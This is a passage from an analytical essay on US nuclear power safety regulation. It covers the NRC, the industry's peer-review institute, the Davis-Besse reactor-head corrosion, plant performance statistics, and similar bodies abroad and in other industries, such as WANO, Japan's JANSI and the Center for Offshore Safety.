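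Commissioner Nils Diaz said that only a handful of Millstone's many problems mattered for safety. He may have been right about the individual problems, but a company that punishes people for reporting minor problems is unlikely to hear about a serious one. GAO's *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action* examined Millstone, Salem in New Jersey and Cooper in Nebraska, all of which had shut down over safety concerns. It found that the NRC had let problems persist because it trusted the plants' backup systems and the companies' promises. The NRC also had no way of making sure that a plant's managers were competent.

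The institute did not prevent Millstone's decline either. It had evaluated the plant in October 1992, and Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut drew on the leaked report to ask the NRC about control room professionalism and releases of radioactive liquid. Selin promised a review. Whatever the institute told Northeast Utilities in private, the company changed its managers only after the whistleblowers went public and the NRC kept the plant closed, much as had happened at Peach Bottom.

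### The threat to the NRC's budget

The industry was telling Congress that the NRC was too strict, even as *Time* was calling it too soft. A 1994 report by the consulting firm Towers Perrin called the NRC's policies a "serious threat to America's nuclear energy resource" and said that inspectors were inconsistent and punished companies for matters that had little to do with safety. Towers Perrin wrote the report for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, which was a partner of the NRC but belonged to the companies that the NRC regulated. The institute also accused the NRC's regional staff of interfering in how companies ran their plants, according to Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*.

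In 1998 Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded the NRC, threatened to cut the agency's staff sharply unless it changed. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* says that he publicly grilled Jackson, that she "promptly" gave way, and that the NRC's fines and citations had dropped markedly by the late 1990s.

The threat probably sped up the NRC's reforms, which had already begun. The commissioners had asked for less prescriptive rules in 1991 and endorsed wider use of risk assessment in 1995. In January 1999, some months after the threat, the staff proposed a whole new system for overseeing plants. Even some critics wanted change. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists thanked a Senate subcommittee for its efforts and asked it to judge the NRC by results instead of plans (*Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists*).

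### The Reactor Oversight Process

The Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced the NRC's old plant grades in April 2000, divides a plant's safety into seven "cornerstones":

- preventing events that could start an accident
- keeping the systems that respond to an accident ready
- maintaining the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- emergency planning
- protecting workers from radiation
- protecting the public from radiation
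- security

Inspectors cover all seven at every plant. This took about 2,165 hours a year per site at first, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King 2026), a proposal to cut the system back. Operators also send the NRC performance figures, such as the number of unplanned scrams. The NRC gives each inspection finding and each figure a color. For most findings about the reactor, the color depends on how much the problem raised the plant's annual chance of a melted core. Green means an increase of less than 1 in a million, White up to 1 in 100,000, Yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and Red anything higher.

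Suppose a mechanic fits the wrong part to a backup generator, and for 30 days it would not have started in an emergency. The plant's usual chance of its core melting is 2 in 100,000 a year, and without the generator it is 6 in 100,000. The difference, 4 in 100,000, applied for 30 of 365 days, so the mistake added about 3.3 in a million to that year's risk, which makes it a White finding. If nobody had noticed for six months, it would have added 2 in 100,000 and been a Yellow finding.

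The company can dispute the color before the NRC makes it final. The agency then uses a published table, the action matrix, to decide what to do. In simplified form, the original version worked like this:

| Plant's results | NRC's response |
| --- | --- |
| All Green | Normal inspections only |
| One White, or two in different cornerstones | Extra inspection to check that the company found and fixed the cause |
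| Two Whites in one cornerstone, or one Yellow | Broader inspection, including whether similar problems exist elsewhere |
| One Red, several Yellows, or a cornerstone that stays weak | Large team inspection of the whole plant and its management |
| Unacceptable performance | Plant may not operate |

The generator finding moves the plant from the first row to the second. If the extra inspection goes well and nothing else happens, the plant returns to the first row after a year. If inspectors find a second White problem in the same cornerstone, such as a faulty emergency pump, the plant moves to the third row.

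Under this system a company can work out in advance how the NRC will respond to a problem, and the public can see why the NRC is watching a plant more closely. But the colors are less exact than they look, because each boundary is ten times the last and the NRC's estimates of the chance of a melted core could be wrong by that much. A finding could easily deserve the next color up or down.

The process is also poorly suited to a plant like Millstone. Most of Millstone's problems would probably have been rated Green individually, and calculations of core damage don't account for managers who intimidate their staff. The institute's evaluators can describe such managers without having to quantify their effect, so their judgment became more important once the NRC stopped grading plants on its own general impressions.

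After Domenici's threat, the NRC still had inspectors at every plant and could close one, as it had shown at Millstone. The institute survived a decade in which the NRC became less strict, but the NRC remained strong enough to back it up.

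## What the safety record shows, including the 2002 failure at Davis-Besse

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979, and no other core has melted. It is harder to show that the institute caused the improvement, or that the usual statistics would reveal a plant heading for an accident. In 2002, workers found a hole in the top of the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant the NRC had considered well run.

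### The figures since 1980

An unplanned scram usually means that something has gone wrong, and the sudden shutdown also strains the equipment. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, followed 47 plants from 1976 to 1991. The NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* covers 1999 to 2008, and NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on a website for people in the industry, starts in 2011. Their counts work out as follows:

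| Years | Scrams per reactor a year |
| --- | --- |
| 1976–79 | 5.4 |
| 1980–85 | 3.7 |
| 1986–91 | 1.8 |
| 1999 | 0.64 |
| 2003 | 0.75 |
| 2008 | 0.29 |
| 2011–26 | about 0.3 |

The early figures cover scrams that began an unplanned outage, while the later ones cover automatic scrams, so the series do not quite match. Some of the early fall came from plants spending more time shut down. The overall drop is far too large for these differences to explain, but it seems to have ended by about 2008.

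Some scrams have causes outside the plant. The 2003 figure includes nine reactors that shut down when a blackout hit the Northeast. The automatic count leaves out scrams that a crew starts by hand, which make up 315 of the 779 scrams that NukeWorker has logged since 2011.

The capacity factor is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. The US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review December 2018* shows it barely rising at first, from 56.3% in 1980 to 58.0% in 1985, then climbing to about 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. NukeWorker's *Nuclear Industry Statistics & Outage Benchmarks* puts it at 91.4% in 2025. The capacity factor mainly measures productivity, so a plant with a broken backup pump can still have an excellent one as long as it doesn't need the pump.

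Workers' radiation doses fell too, from nearly 800 person-rem per reactor in 1980 to around 120 in 2000, and they have stayed below 100 since about 2010. The NRC reports these doses every year, most recently in *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*. They depend mostly on how much work a plant has to do near radioactive equipment and how well it plans that work.

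The NRC also counted "significant events", the mishaps its staff judged most serious. These fell from around two per reactor a year in the mid-1980s to about one a year for every ten reactors in the late 1990s. In 1989, though, the NRC noted that six of its seven indicators had leveled off or risen slightly, while scrams kept falling. A decade later, NRC staff cited the long-term improvement as an important reason to replace the old plant grades with the Reactor Oversight Process.

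For 2025, the NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors in the top category of that process, five in the second and none in the three lower categories. The five were Hope Creek in New Jersey, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, one reactor at South Texas and both at Watts Bar in Tennessee. Each had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve. One of the 90 in the top category, Palisades in Michigan, had not yet restarted after a long shutdown.

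The ratings do little to distinguish plants because so many are in one category. The Union of Concerned Scientists ranked sites by the number of problems NRC inspectors had found from 2022 to 2024, giving more weight to serious ones, and named the worst 13. Any ranking has a bottom quarter, so being on the list does not make a plant dangerous, but the ranking does show differences that the NRC's categories do not capture.

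### What a record without meltdowns can prove

None of these figures measures the chance of a melted core. Meltdowns are so rare that counting them does not help much either.

American reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. If the real risk were 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year, we would expect three meltdowns in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. The record is therefore decent evidence that the average risk was lower than 1 in 1,500, but it cannot show how much lower. The NRC's 1985 estimate of the risk of a severe accident works out to about 1 in 2,900 per reactor per year. If the industry had never reduced the risk below that level, the chance of seeing no meltdowns would still have been about 1 in 5.

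Fewer scrams should reduce the risk somewhat. In the invented event tree for a small leak, the feedwater failed twice a year and the core melted once in 5,000 years. If the feedwater failed only once every five years, the core would melt this way once in 50,000 years, as long as the valve, the crew and the emergency pumps worked as well as before. A plant's scram count does not measure how well they work.

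Before the accident, Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor had the lowest risk of an unplanned outage among the 47 plants that David and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the average. But it had the same valve flaw as the reactor that was damaged.

### Whether the reforms caused the improvement

Simple counts of outages can mislead, because a reactor that has just restarted after long repairs is more likely to shut down again than one that stopped briefly for a test. David and colleagues therefore estimated the chance that a running reactor would have an unplanned outage at a given moment, given how long it had been running. They used 5,349 stretches of operation and adjusted for the length of the previous outage, the time since refueling and the problems of a plant's first year.

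On average, this risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower in 1986–91 (95% confidence interval 44% to 54%). The fall was statistically significant at 27 of the 47 plants, and no plant had a significant increase over the whole period.

David and colleagues give two reasons to think the reforms played a major role. First, plants normally improve fastest when they are young, as crews fix early faults and get used to the equipment, but these plants improved faster in the late 1980s, when most were well into their second decade. Second, that is about when the reforms should have started to show results, because training programs and control room changes took years to finish. The industry's training staff grew eightfold from 1979 to 1989, and full-scale control room simulators increased from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988.

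The worst plants also improved most. Risk fell significantly at 12 of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, compared with only three of the 15 with the lowest. The NRC and the institute both concentrated on weak plants, so this pattern is what we would expect if the reforms worked.

Luck could also explain part of this pattern. Some plants probably had an unusually bad run in the late 1970s and would have improved anyway. David and colleagues find this implausible because the best plants did not get worse. But the average risk halved, so a good plant whose risk hardly changed still ended up closer to the average. Luck cannot explain why the average fell so much, and their other argument, based on timing, is stronger.

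Neither argument separates the institute's effect from the NRC's. By the end of 1980, every utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined the institute, and the NRC was imposing its new requirements on the same plants. To isolate the institute's effect, a researcher would need similar plants that stayed outside it, and there were none. The next best approach would be to compare plants before and after the institute's evaluations, or plants that got a lot of help with those that got little, but the institute keeps most of the necessary records confidential.

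There is some indirect evidence that management, the institute's specialty, mattered. At ten of the sample's 11 sites with more than one reactor, the reactors had similar outage risks and improved by similar amounts, while reactors of the same make and age at different companies often had very different risks. David and colleagues suggest that management quality is one likely reason. However, reactors at the same site usually also share a design and are about the same age.

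Another problem with NRC inspection data is that inspectors miss violations. Suppose one plant has 10 violations and a careful inspector finds 80% of them, while another has 12 and a less careful inspector finds half. The records will show eight violations at the better plant and six at the worse one. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used more than a thousand NRC inspections to model how often violations occur, allowing for those that inspectors miss and those that persist from one inspection to the next. Feinstein also used the models to compare inspectors' detection rates and test whether undetected violations are associated with abnormal events at plants. Without adjustments like these, a plant could appear to get worse after 1979 only because the NRC was inspecting it more closely.

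Khan's 1998 master's thesis at MIT, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, combined a computer model of how information flows between the institute and the industry with an existing model of a nuclear utility. In the simulation, the institute's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). This result helps explain how the institute could improve a plant's performance, but it is weak evidence that the institute did so, because it depends on the model's assumption about how much plants learn from the institute.

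### Age, money and larger fleets

The fleet grew from 71 reactors in 1980 to 96 in 1985, so many reactors were new in the mid-1980s. Some of the later improvement in the industry's averages must have come from fixing early faults in these new reactors. David and colleagues largely avoided this problem by studying only plants in commercial operation before 1976.

Some of the newer reactors may also have been better from the start. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that plants with longer NRC reviews before an operating license had fewer reportable safety events once they were running, after accounting for many other differences. The reviews may have caught faults, or the plants that got long reviews may have differed in ways the data do not capture.

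Devanney credits the institute with much of the improvement in the 1980s, including shorter refueling outages, but thinks much of the rise in capacity factors came from demand catching up with an oversupply of power plants. That could have happened at a few utilities, but reactors are cheap to fuel, so a utility with too many power plants would normally turn down its coal or gas plants first.

Profit is a better rival explanation, at least for later years. Utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors when states restructured their electricity markets. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that restructuring and the resulting mergers were associated with a roughly 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because outages got shorter. They valued the extra electricity at $2.5 billion a year. Picker (2011), summarizing their working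 paper in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, estimates that a typical plant earns about $120,000 in profit for each additional hour it operates.

By then, the three largest companies controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A company with a large fleet can move experienced managers between plants and use the same methods at all of them. In Davis and Wolfram's early results, though, fleet size explained very little of the gain.

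Restructuring also came too late to explain most of the improvement. Capacity factors rose from 58% in 1985 to about 88% in 2000, and the first sales took place only in 1999. During the 1980s, some states had begun rewarding utilities for running their reactors more, with mixed results.

Because only some reactors were sold, researchers can compare them with the rest, but they can't make a similar comparison for the institute. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed in the two groups. For example, if unsafe events fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at the others, Hausman would attribute 0.3 of the fall at the sold reactors to a national trend and the other 0.2 to the sale.

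Hausman found that safety improved at the reactors that changed hands. They had fewer fires, fewer malfunctions that could start an accident and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates were noisy because unsafe events are rare. Hausman also warned in a summary for LSE that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that the result might not hold if regulation became weaker or a plant was about to close.

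Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the part of this analysis that used unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. In both studies, restructuring did not clearly make these shutdowns more common, but the evidence for an improvement is not very convincing because it depends so much on two years.

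The profit motive also gives companies a reason to seek the institute's advice on avoiding shutdowns. Jeff Place, the institute's executive vice president of industry strategy, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million. The institute's annual budget of about $110 million equals the cost of about 11 such scrams, or about one for every nine reactors.

The reforms after Three Mile Island probably account for a good part of the improvement in the 1980s, since that improvement came before restructuring and at plants that were past their early faults. How much of it was due to the NRC and how much to the institute is mostly guesswork.

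### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In 2002, the utility FirstEnergy owned Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had the 1977 accident. The top of the plant's reactor vessel, called the head, was a steel dome more than six inches thick. Dozens of metal tubes called nozzles passed through the dome, most of them for the control rods.

The water in the reactor contains boric acid, because boron absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. A thin stainless steel lining protects the inside of the vessel. If the water leaks out, it boils away and leaves concentrated acid that can eat through ordinary steel.

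At least one nozzle cracked and began leaking during the 1990s. Over several years, the acid ate a hole about the size of a football through the full thickness of the head. By 2002 only the lining, less than half an inch thick, was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The lining was not designed to hold that pressure, and it had started to bulge.

The emergency pumps were meant to replace the lost water if the lining burst. But during the shutdown that followed the hole's discovery, engineers found that debris could have clogged the emergency sump and damaged some of the pumps. The NRC had declared the sump problem resolved in 1985. It later estimated that these faults together had given the reactor about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before workers found the hole.

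### The signs that people missed

The company had plenty of warnings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections* includes a photograph from the spring 2000 refueling outage that shows rusty streams running down the reactor head. The company assumed that water had leaked onto the head from above, and it restarted the reactor after workers had removed only some of the deposits. Workers could see the head only through small openings in the structure around it, and the company had repeatedly put off cutting larger ones since the early 1990s.

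Boric acid was also collecting on the air coolers inside the containment building. From 1999, rust clogged the filters on the radiation monitors so quickly that workers eventually had to change them every day or two. The rust was coming from the reactor head, but the company did not realize this.

The NRC had known about this kind of corrosion for years. In 1988 it had told operators of pressurized water reactors to set up programs to find boric acid leaks. Its inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about the coolers and the filters, and in 2000 at least one of them saw a company report about deposits on the head and did not follow up on it.

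The NRC nearly forced an inspection in late 2001. Workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found cracks running around some nozzles, which could eventually let a nozzle shoot out of the head. In August the agency asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refueling outage at the end of March 2002.

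NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. The company responded with risk calculations and assurances, some of them false, about its earlier inspections, and the two sides settled on 16 February as the shutdown date. Workers found the hole in early March, while repairing a cracked nozzle.

That December, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the cost to FirstEnergy. The inspector general also thought the NRC had in effect demanded proof of danger before it would act. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected these findings.

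The delay was a bad decision, but it did not create the hole. It lasted less than seven weeks, and the acid had been corroding the metal for years, so an inspection in December would have found nearly the same damage. The company and the NRC had a much better opportunity to catch the problem in the spring of 2000, when the reactor was already shut for refueling and the rust was visible.

The institute had been evaluating Davis-Besse since the 1980s, and it did not prevent the failure either. It has not published its evaluations from the years when the hole was growing, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what went wrong. Its teams may have missed the boric acid, which would be a failure of inspection, or they may have warned the company and been ignored, which would be a failure of peer pressure like the one at Peach Bottom.

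### Penalties and changes

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million. In 2005 the NRC fined the company about $5.5 million, the agency's largest fine up to then. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries later convicted two former employees of concealing information from the agency. As at Peach Bottom, the shutdown cost the company far more than any fine.

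FirstEnergy replaced senior managers at the plant and bought an unused reactor head from a canceled plant in Michigan. By 2010 some of the nozzles on that head had also cracked, but workers found the cracks during an inspection, before the acid had done similar damage.

In 2003 the NRC ordered operators of all pressurized water reactors to inspect their reactor vessel heads on a fixed schedule, and later wrote the requirement into its rules. An internal task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency accepted most of them. In 2006 the NRC also changed the Reactor Oversight Process to look more closely at safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put safety first. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) concluded that the agency's oversight had improved but still needed refinement.

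The institute sent its members a report on Davis-Besse in late 2002, asking them to discuss the case with their managers and look for similar weaknesses in their own plants. In 2004 it published principles for a strong safety culture. Both responses were sensible, but the institute had been criticizing this kind of management since the 1980s. At Davis-Besse it either missed the management's failures or did not get the company to act on them, and new principles do not necessarily help with either problem.

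### Why good ratings can hide a decline

Davis-Besse's good reputation before 2002 made the hole harder to find. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. Spending less time on good plants is reasonable because inspectors have limited time, but it lets a good plant get worse for longer before anyone outside the company notices.

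Slow damage also has little effect on the usual figures. A small leak does not scram a reactor or affect its emergency systems, and it barely changes the plant's output. But repairing it means shutting down, which lowers the capacity factor right away. So a company that ignores the leak can have better figures for several years than one that fixes it.

Bad management can be just as hard to see in the numbers. David and colleagues estimated that the average risk of an unplanned outage in 1980–85 was 0.80 times the average before the accident. Peach Bottom's two reactors were at 0.86 and 0.68, one slightly worse than average and the other better. In 1984, the institute's evaluators found, mostly by watching people work and talking to them, that the plant was getting worse.

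In their review of the 2004 figures, NRC staff acknowledged limits to what industry trends can track and said they relied on the Reactor Oversight Process for problems at particular plants. However, the top category of that process is now so crowded that a bad plant could easily go unnoticed there. Suppose five of the 95 reactors had a serious hidden problem and the NRC's system detected one of them in a given year. The other four would be in the top category with dozens of sound reactors, and the ratings would not distinguish them.

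Site visitors can find problems that don't show up in ratings, but only if they know where to look. Davis-Besse's reactor head was inside the containment building, where people rarely go while the reactor is running. To find the damage, a visiting team would have had to come during a refueling outage or ask why the plant was replacing its air filters so often.

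## Copies of the institute in other countries and industries, 1989 to 2013

Every American operator joined the institute, so the best remaining evidence of what made it work comes from the organizations that copied it, usually after an accident of their own. Each copy left something out, such as regular grades or a regulator willing to act, and several were much weaker. Researchers have best measured the effects of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, though it was not a copy.

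### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

A little over a year after the Chernobyl explosion, executives from 29 countries met in Paris, and nearly all agreed to form an international safety organization. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989 because an accident at any plant could hurt them all, much the same reason American utilities had founded the institute. Zack Pate, who led the institute during the Peach Bottom affair, helped create WANO and chaired it until 2002. The NRC's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002), the transcript of a briefing he gave that May, is a frank account of how the two organizations differed.

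WANO attracted members easily. By 2002 its members ran about 440 reactors in all 32 countries that had nuclear power plants. WANO modeled its reviews closely on the institute's plant evaluations. At the Loviisa plant in Finland, which has Soviet-designed reactors, about nine of the roughly 16 reviewers came from WANO's Moscow center and the rest from its centers in Paris, Atlanta and Tokyo. The team could talk to the plant's staff in Russian and wrote its report in English.

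The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) started without any reviews, then tried them out at two plants in each region in 1992 and 1993. Reviews were still voluntary in 2002. A company that agreed to one could decline a grade, and only about a quarter of the countries asked for grades. Because not everyone was graded, WANO could not rank chief executives in front of each other. It aimed to review each plant at least every six years, and many members chose every three. The institute evaluated American plants every two years. WANO did not accredit training, and it seldom sent help to a struggling plant because the region had to find someone who knew the language and culture.

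WANO also had fewer ways than the institute to deal with a company that ignored it. NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan recalled that in about 1998 a letter from the institute to the board of Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago utility, got a response that the NRC's own watch lists had not. When WANO's reviewers found serious problems at Chernobyl's third reactor, which was still running, WANO set aside its confidentiality policy. It asked the owner to send a summary to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, and informed the G7 governments. US vice president Al Gore then wrote to Ukraine's president to encourage improvements. This was a lot of pressure, but WANO could hardly involve governments at that level for every badly run plant.

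WANO could not count on national regulators either. Pate told the commissioners that some countries' regulators lacked independence or authority, but he would not name the countries. Blandford and May (2012) add in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* that WANO had no financial incentives to offer, whereas American insurers and investors use the institute's ratings. They conclude that WANO mostly shared information because it lacked authority.

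Sharing information did help. Plants around the world sent WANO the same performance figures, and Pate said that managers who saw they were in the bottom quarter contacted better plants without WANO having to ask. The bottom quarter's score on WANO's combined index of reactor performance rose from 42.5 in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, as plants aged past their early faults and owners wanted more output, but a database is a cheap way to produce even part of it.

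*Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate 2011), a presentation by WANO's managing director, reported that performance had leveled off over the previous five years. Reviews had been obligatory since 2006, but 21 stations were missing the six-year goal, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. About 30 reactors never reported events to WANO. In 2010, 62% of the most important events were directly related to lessons the industry had already recorded.

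The lessons of a French flood, for example, did not spread to other countries. In December 1999 a storm flooded the Le Blayais plant near Bordeaux, cut off most of its power supplies and disabled some of its emergency cooling equipment. The owner, EDF, spent years reviewing flood risks, and the upgrades at French plants cost about €110 million. Blandford and May could not tell what other countries had learned from the flood.

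### What WANO changed after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. Three reactor cores melted because the crews could not cool them.

Felgate opened his presentation by comparing the world's nuclear accidents, then asked, "Did WANO fail?" WANO's official answer that October was that Fukushima "was not a failure of WANO" but had revealed some gaps, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. This is partly fair, because the plant's main weakness was a design that could not withstand a large tsunami, and WANO reviewed how companies ran their plants. But Pate had told the NRC nine years earlier that WANO's reviews took only a minimal look at design and should do more. Laurent Stricker, WANO's chairman in 2011, was more critical than the official statement. He called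 the industry overconfident and said WANO had not yet applied the lessons of past disasters to reactor design, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011).

In October 2011 WANO's members unanimously approved a set of reforms. Felgate (2012), in a second document titled *Post-Fukushima WANO*, listed twelve, most of which made WANO more like the institute. WANO would review plants every four years instead of six, give each one an assessment or grade, and review the head office of every member company. It would also cover emergency planning, stored fuel and some aspects of design. WANO expected its staff to grow from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400 by 2014. Jeff Place told Gallier that the institute has more recently been helping WANO adopt a version of continuous monitoring.

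WANO continued to keep its reviews secret. In 2012 its president, Vladimir Asmolov, said that it should publish them. Its next chairman, Jacques Regaldo, told the journalist Will Dalrymple that this would not happen soon, because "People say things differently when they know what they say is public." Regaldo also would not share the results of WANO's review of its own offices. The twelve reforms included a promise of more transparency, but this meant sharing information among the members (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018).

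Regaldo also said that events were now being reported from every reactor. That is an improvement, but plant staff may not report every event. In February 2012, with WANO's reforms already under way, workers at the Kori plant in South Korea accidentally cut off a reactor's outside power. One backup generator was out for maintenance and the other failed to start, so the reactor went without cooling for 19 minutes. The station manager hid this from the regulator and the company's head office.

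### Japan's two institutes

In 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, accidentally set off a nuclear chain reaction. The country's utilities and other nuclear companies responded by forming a network to review one another and share safety information. In 2005 the network became part of the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), an industry body modeled on the American institute. JANTI ran peer reviews and analyzed events at plants, and by 2012 it had 123 member companies, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese industry bolsters nuclear safety cooperation*.

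None of this led Fukushima's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to protect the plant. Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that the plant would have survived the tsunami if TEPCO had upgraded its design to match the best international practice. There was evidence that a huge tsunami hit the region about once every thousand years. In 2008, preliminary simulations suggested that TEPCO had seriously underestimated the danger, but the company did not follow them up and told the regulator about them only on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

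The Japanese inquiries wrote much more about TEPCO and its regulator than about JANTI. The parliamentary commission, which reported in 2012, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the company. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Katsuta and Suzuki (2020), in *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, also name the failure of the regulatory system as one of the main causes. So a company that ignored a harsh review from JANTI would have had little reason to fear the regulator.

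The industry was fairly candid about its own part. When it replaced JANTI with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI) in November 2012, Makoto Yagi, the chairman of the utilities' federation, spoke of "insufficient efforts in the past." In an early presentation, JANSI (2013) asked whether companies had really been trying to improve safety or had been content just to comply with the rules. William Lee had made the same admission about American utilities in 1980.

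Neither statement explains exactly what JANTI did wrong, but the design of its replacement, JANSI, suggests what the industry thought was missing. JANSI's chairman alone approves its technical evaluations, so the operators cannot soften them. About four times a year, the chief executives of all the operators meet, and the chairman gives them recommendations in front of one another and asks them to commit to improvements. The presentation labels this "peer pressure". Each plant also has a senior JANSI representative who visits regularly to check on progress between reviews.

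The effect of these changes is hard to judge. Japan set up an independent nuclear regulator in the same year, so any improvement could be due to either. Nearly all of the country's reactors were also shut down when JANSI opened, which left it few running plants to evaluate.

### The transmission forum

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. Electricity Forum's *Electric Industry Is Urged to Be More Tightly Linked* reports that engineers at a conference afterward discussed whether control rooms should undergo peer inspections, as nuclear plants did.

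In 2006, 16 companies that run high-voltage power lines formed a forum to do this, now called the North American Transmission Forum. T&D World's *Grid* later counted 74 members, which together owned about 80% of the high-voltage network by length. A team of about 20 people, mostly experts from other members, visits a company for a week and tells it what it does well and badly. The forum also shares good ideas among its members and aims for a higher standard than the law requires.

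The law had also become stricter. Reliability standards were voluntary until the blackout, although bills to make them compulsory had been circulating since 1998 (First and Faugust, 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*). Congress passed such a law in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) now writes the standards, a federal commission approves them, and companies that break them can face large fines. This is close to a supervised self-regulatory organization, in which an industry-run body makes compulsory rules under a government agency's control.

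The forum began inside NERC, whose board was still dealing with the forum's charter in July 2008, according to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees* (2008). It later became a separate organization, which was sensible because engineers are unlikely to discuss their mistakes freely with an organization that can fine their employer. The American institute had also stayed separate from the NRC.

North America has not had another cascading blackout on the scale of 2003. This is weak evidence that the forum works, since the two great Northeast blackouts, in 1965 and 2003, were 38 years apart. Compulsory standards also arrived at almost the same time as the forum, so we can't credit any improvement to either one alone.

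### The Center for Offshore Safety

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. The presidential commission investigating it invited two of the institute's officials to a meeting that August. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* quotes Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, as saying that when the institute's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately." Morris knew far more about what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors than at its coal plants.

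The article attributes the institute's success to private criticism and the involvement of chief executives, not to federal authority. That is hard to believe after Peach Bottom. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, wanted any new oil industry body to supplement strong federal regulation.

Oil companies had a shared interest in preventing accidents. After the spill from a BP well, the government halted deepwater drilling for several months, including by companies that were not involved in the spill. In its January 2011 report, the commission urged the industry to set up its own safety institute. It also saw obstacles that the nuclear utilities had not faced in 1979. Oil companies compete with each other and guard their technology, and the largest can afford to go without much outside insurance, so an insurer would have less leverage over them.

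The commission insisted that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), because API was the industry's main lobbyist and also wrote many of its technical standards. An organization that lobbies against new regulations has a conflict of interest if it finds evidence that they are necessary. But in 2011 API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization. This had some practical advantages, since API already had the members, the committees and a standard for managing offshore safety, but it meant that the center answered to API.

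The center's members are companies that drill in deep water or supply those that do. Each must have a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for identifying hazards, training workers and controlling changes to equipment. The center approves the outside firms that audit these systems, and it collects incident reports from members and publishes the combined figures. Unlike the American institute, whose evaluators caught the careless handovers at Peach Bottom only by watching them, the center does not send its own teams of peers to watch crews at work and grade each company.

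Federal regulators gave the audits some force by making safety management systems compulsory after the spill and, in 2013, requiring companies to use auditors accredited by an approved organization. The center took on the job of accrediting them. The NRC similarly relies on the institute to accredit training, but the center offers much less than the institute beyond accreditation.

A 2016 National Academies report, *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, noted that the center was still not independent of API and that many offshore companies did not belong to it. The report repeated the commission's call for an independent body. Nobody has shown whether the center reduces serious accidents among its members, and blowouts like Deepwater Horizon are too rare for accident counts to answer the question.

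### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaking from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies began a program called Responsible Care the next year. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and dealing with neighbors. During the 1990s the companies largely assessed their own progress and faced no real penalty for falling behind.

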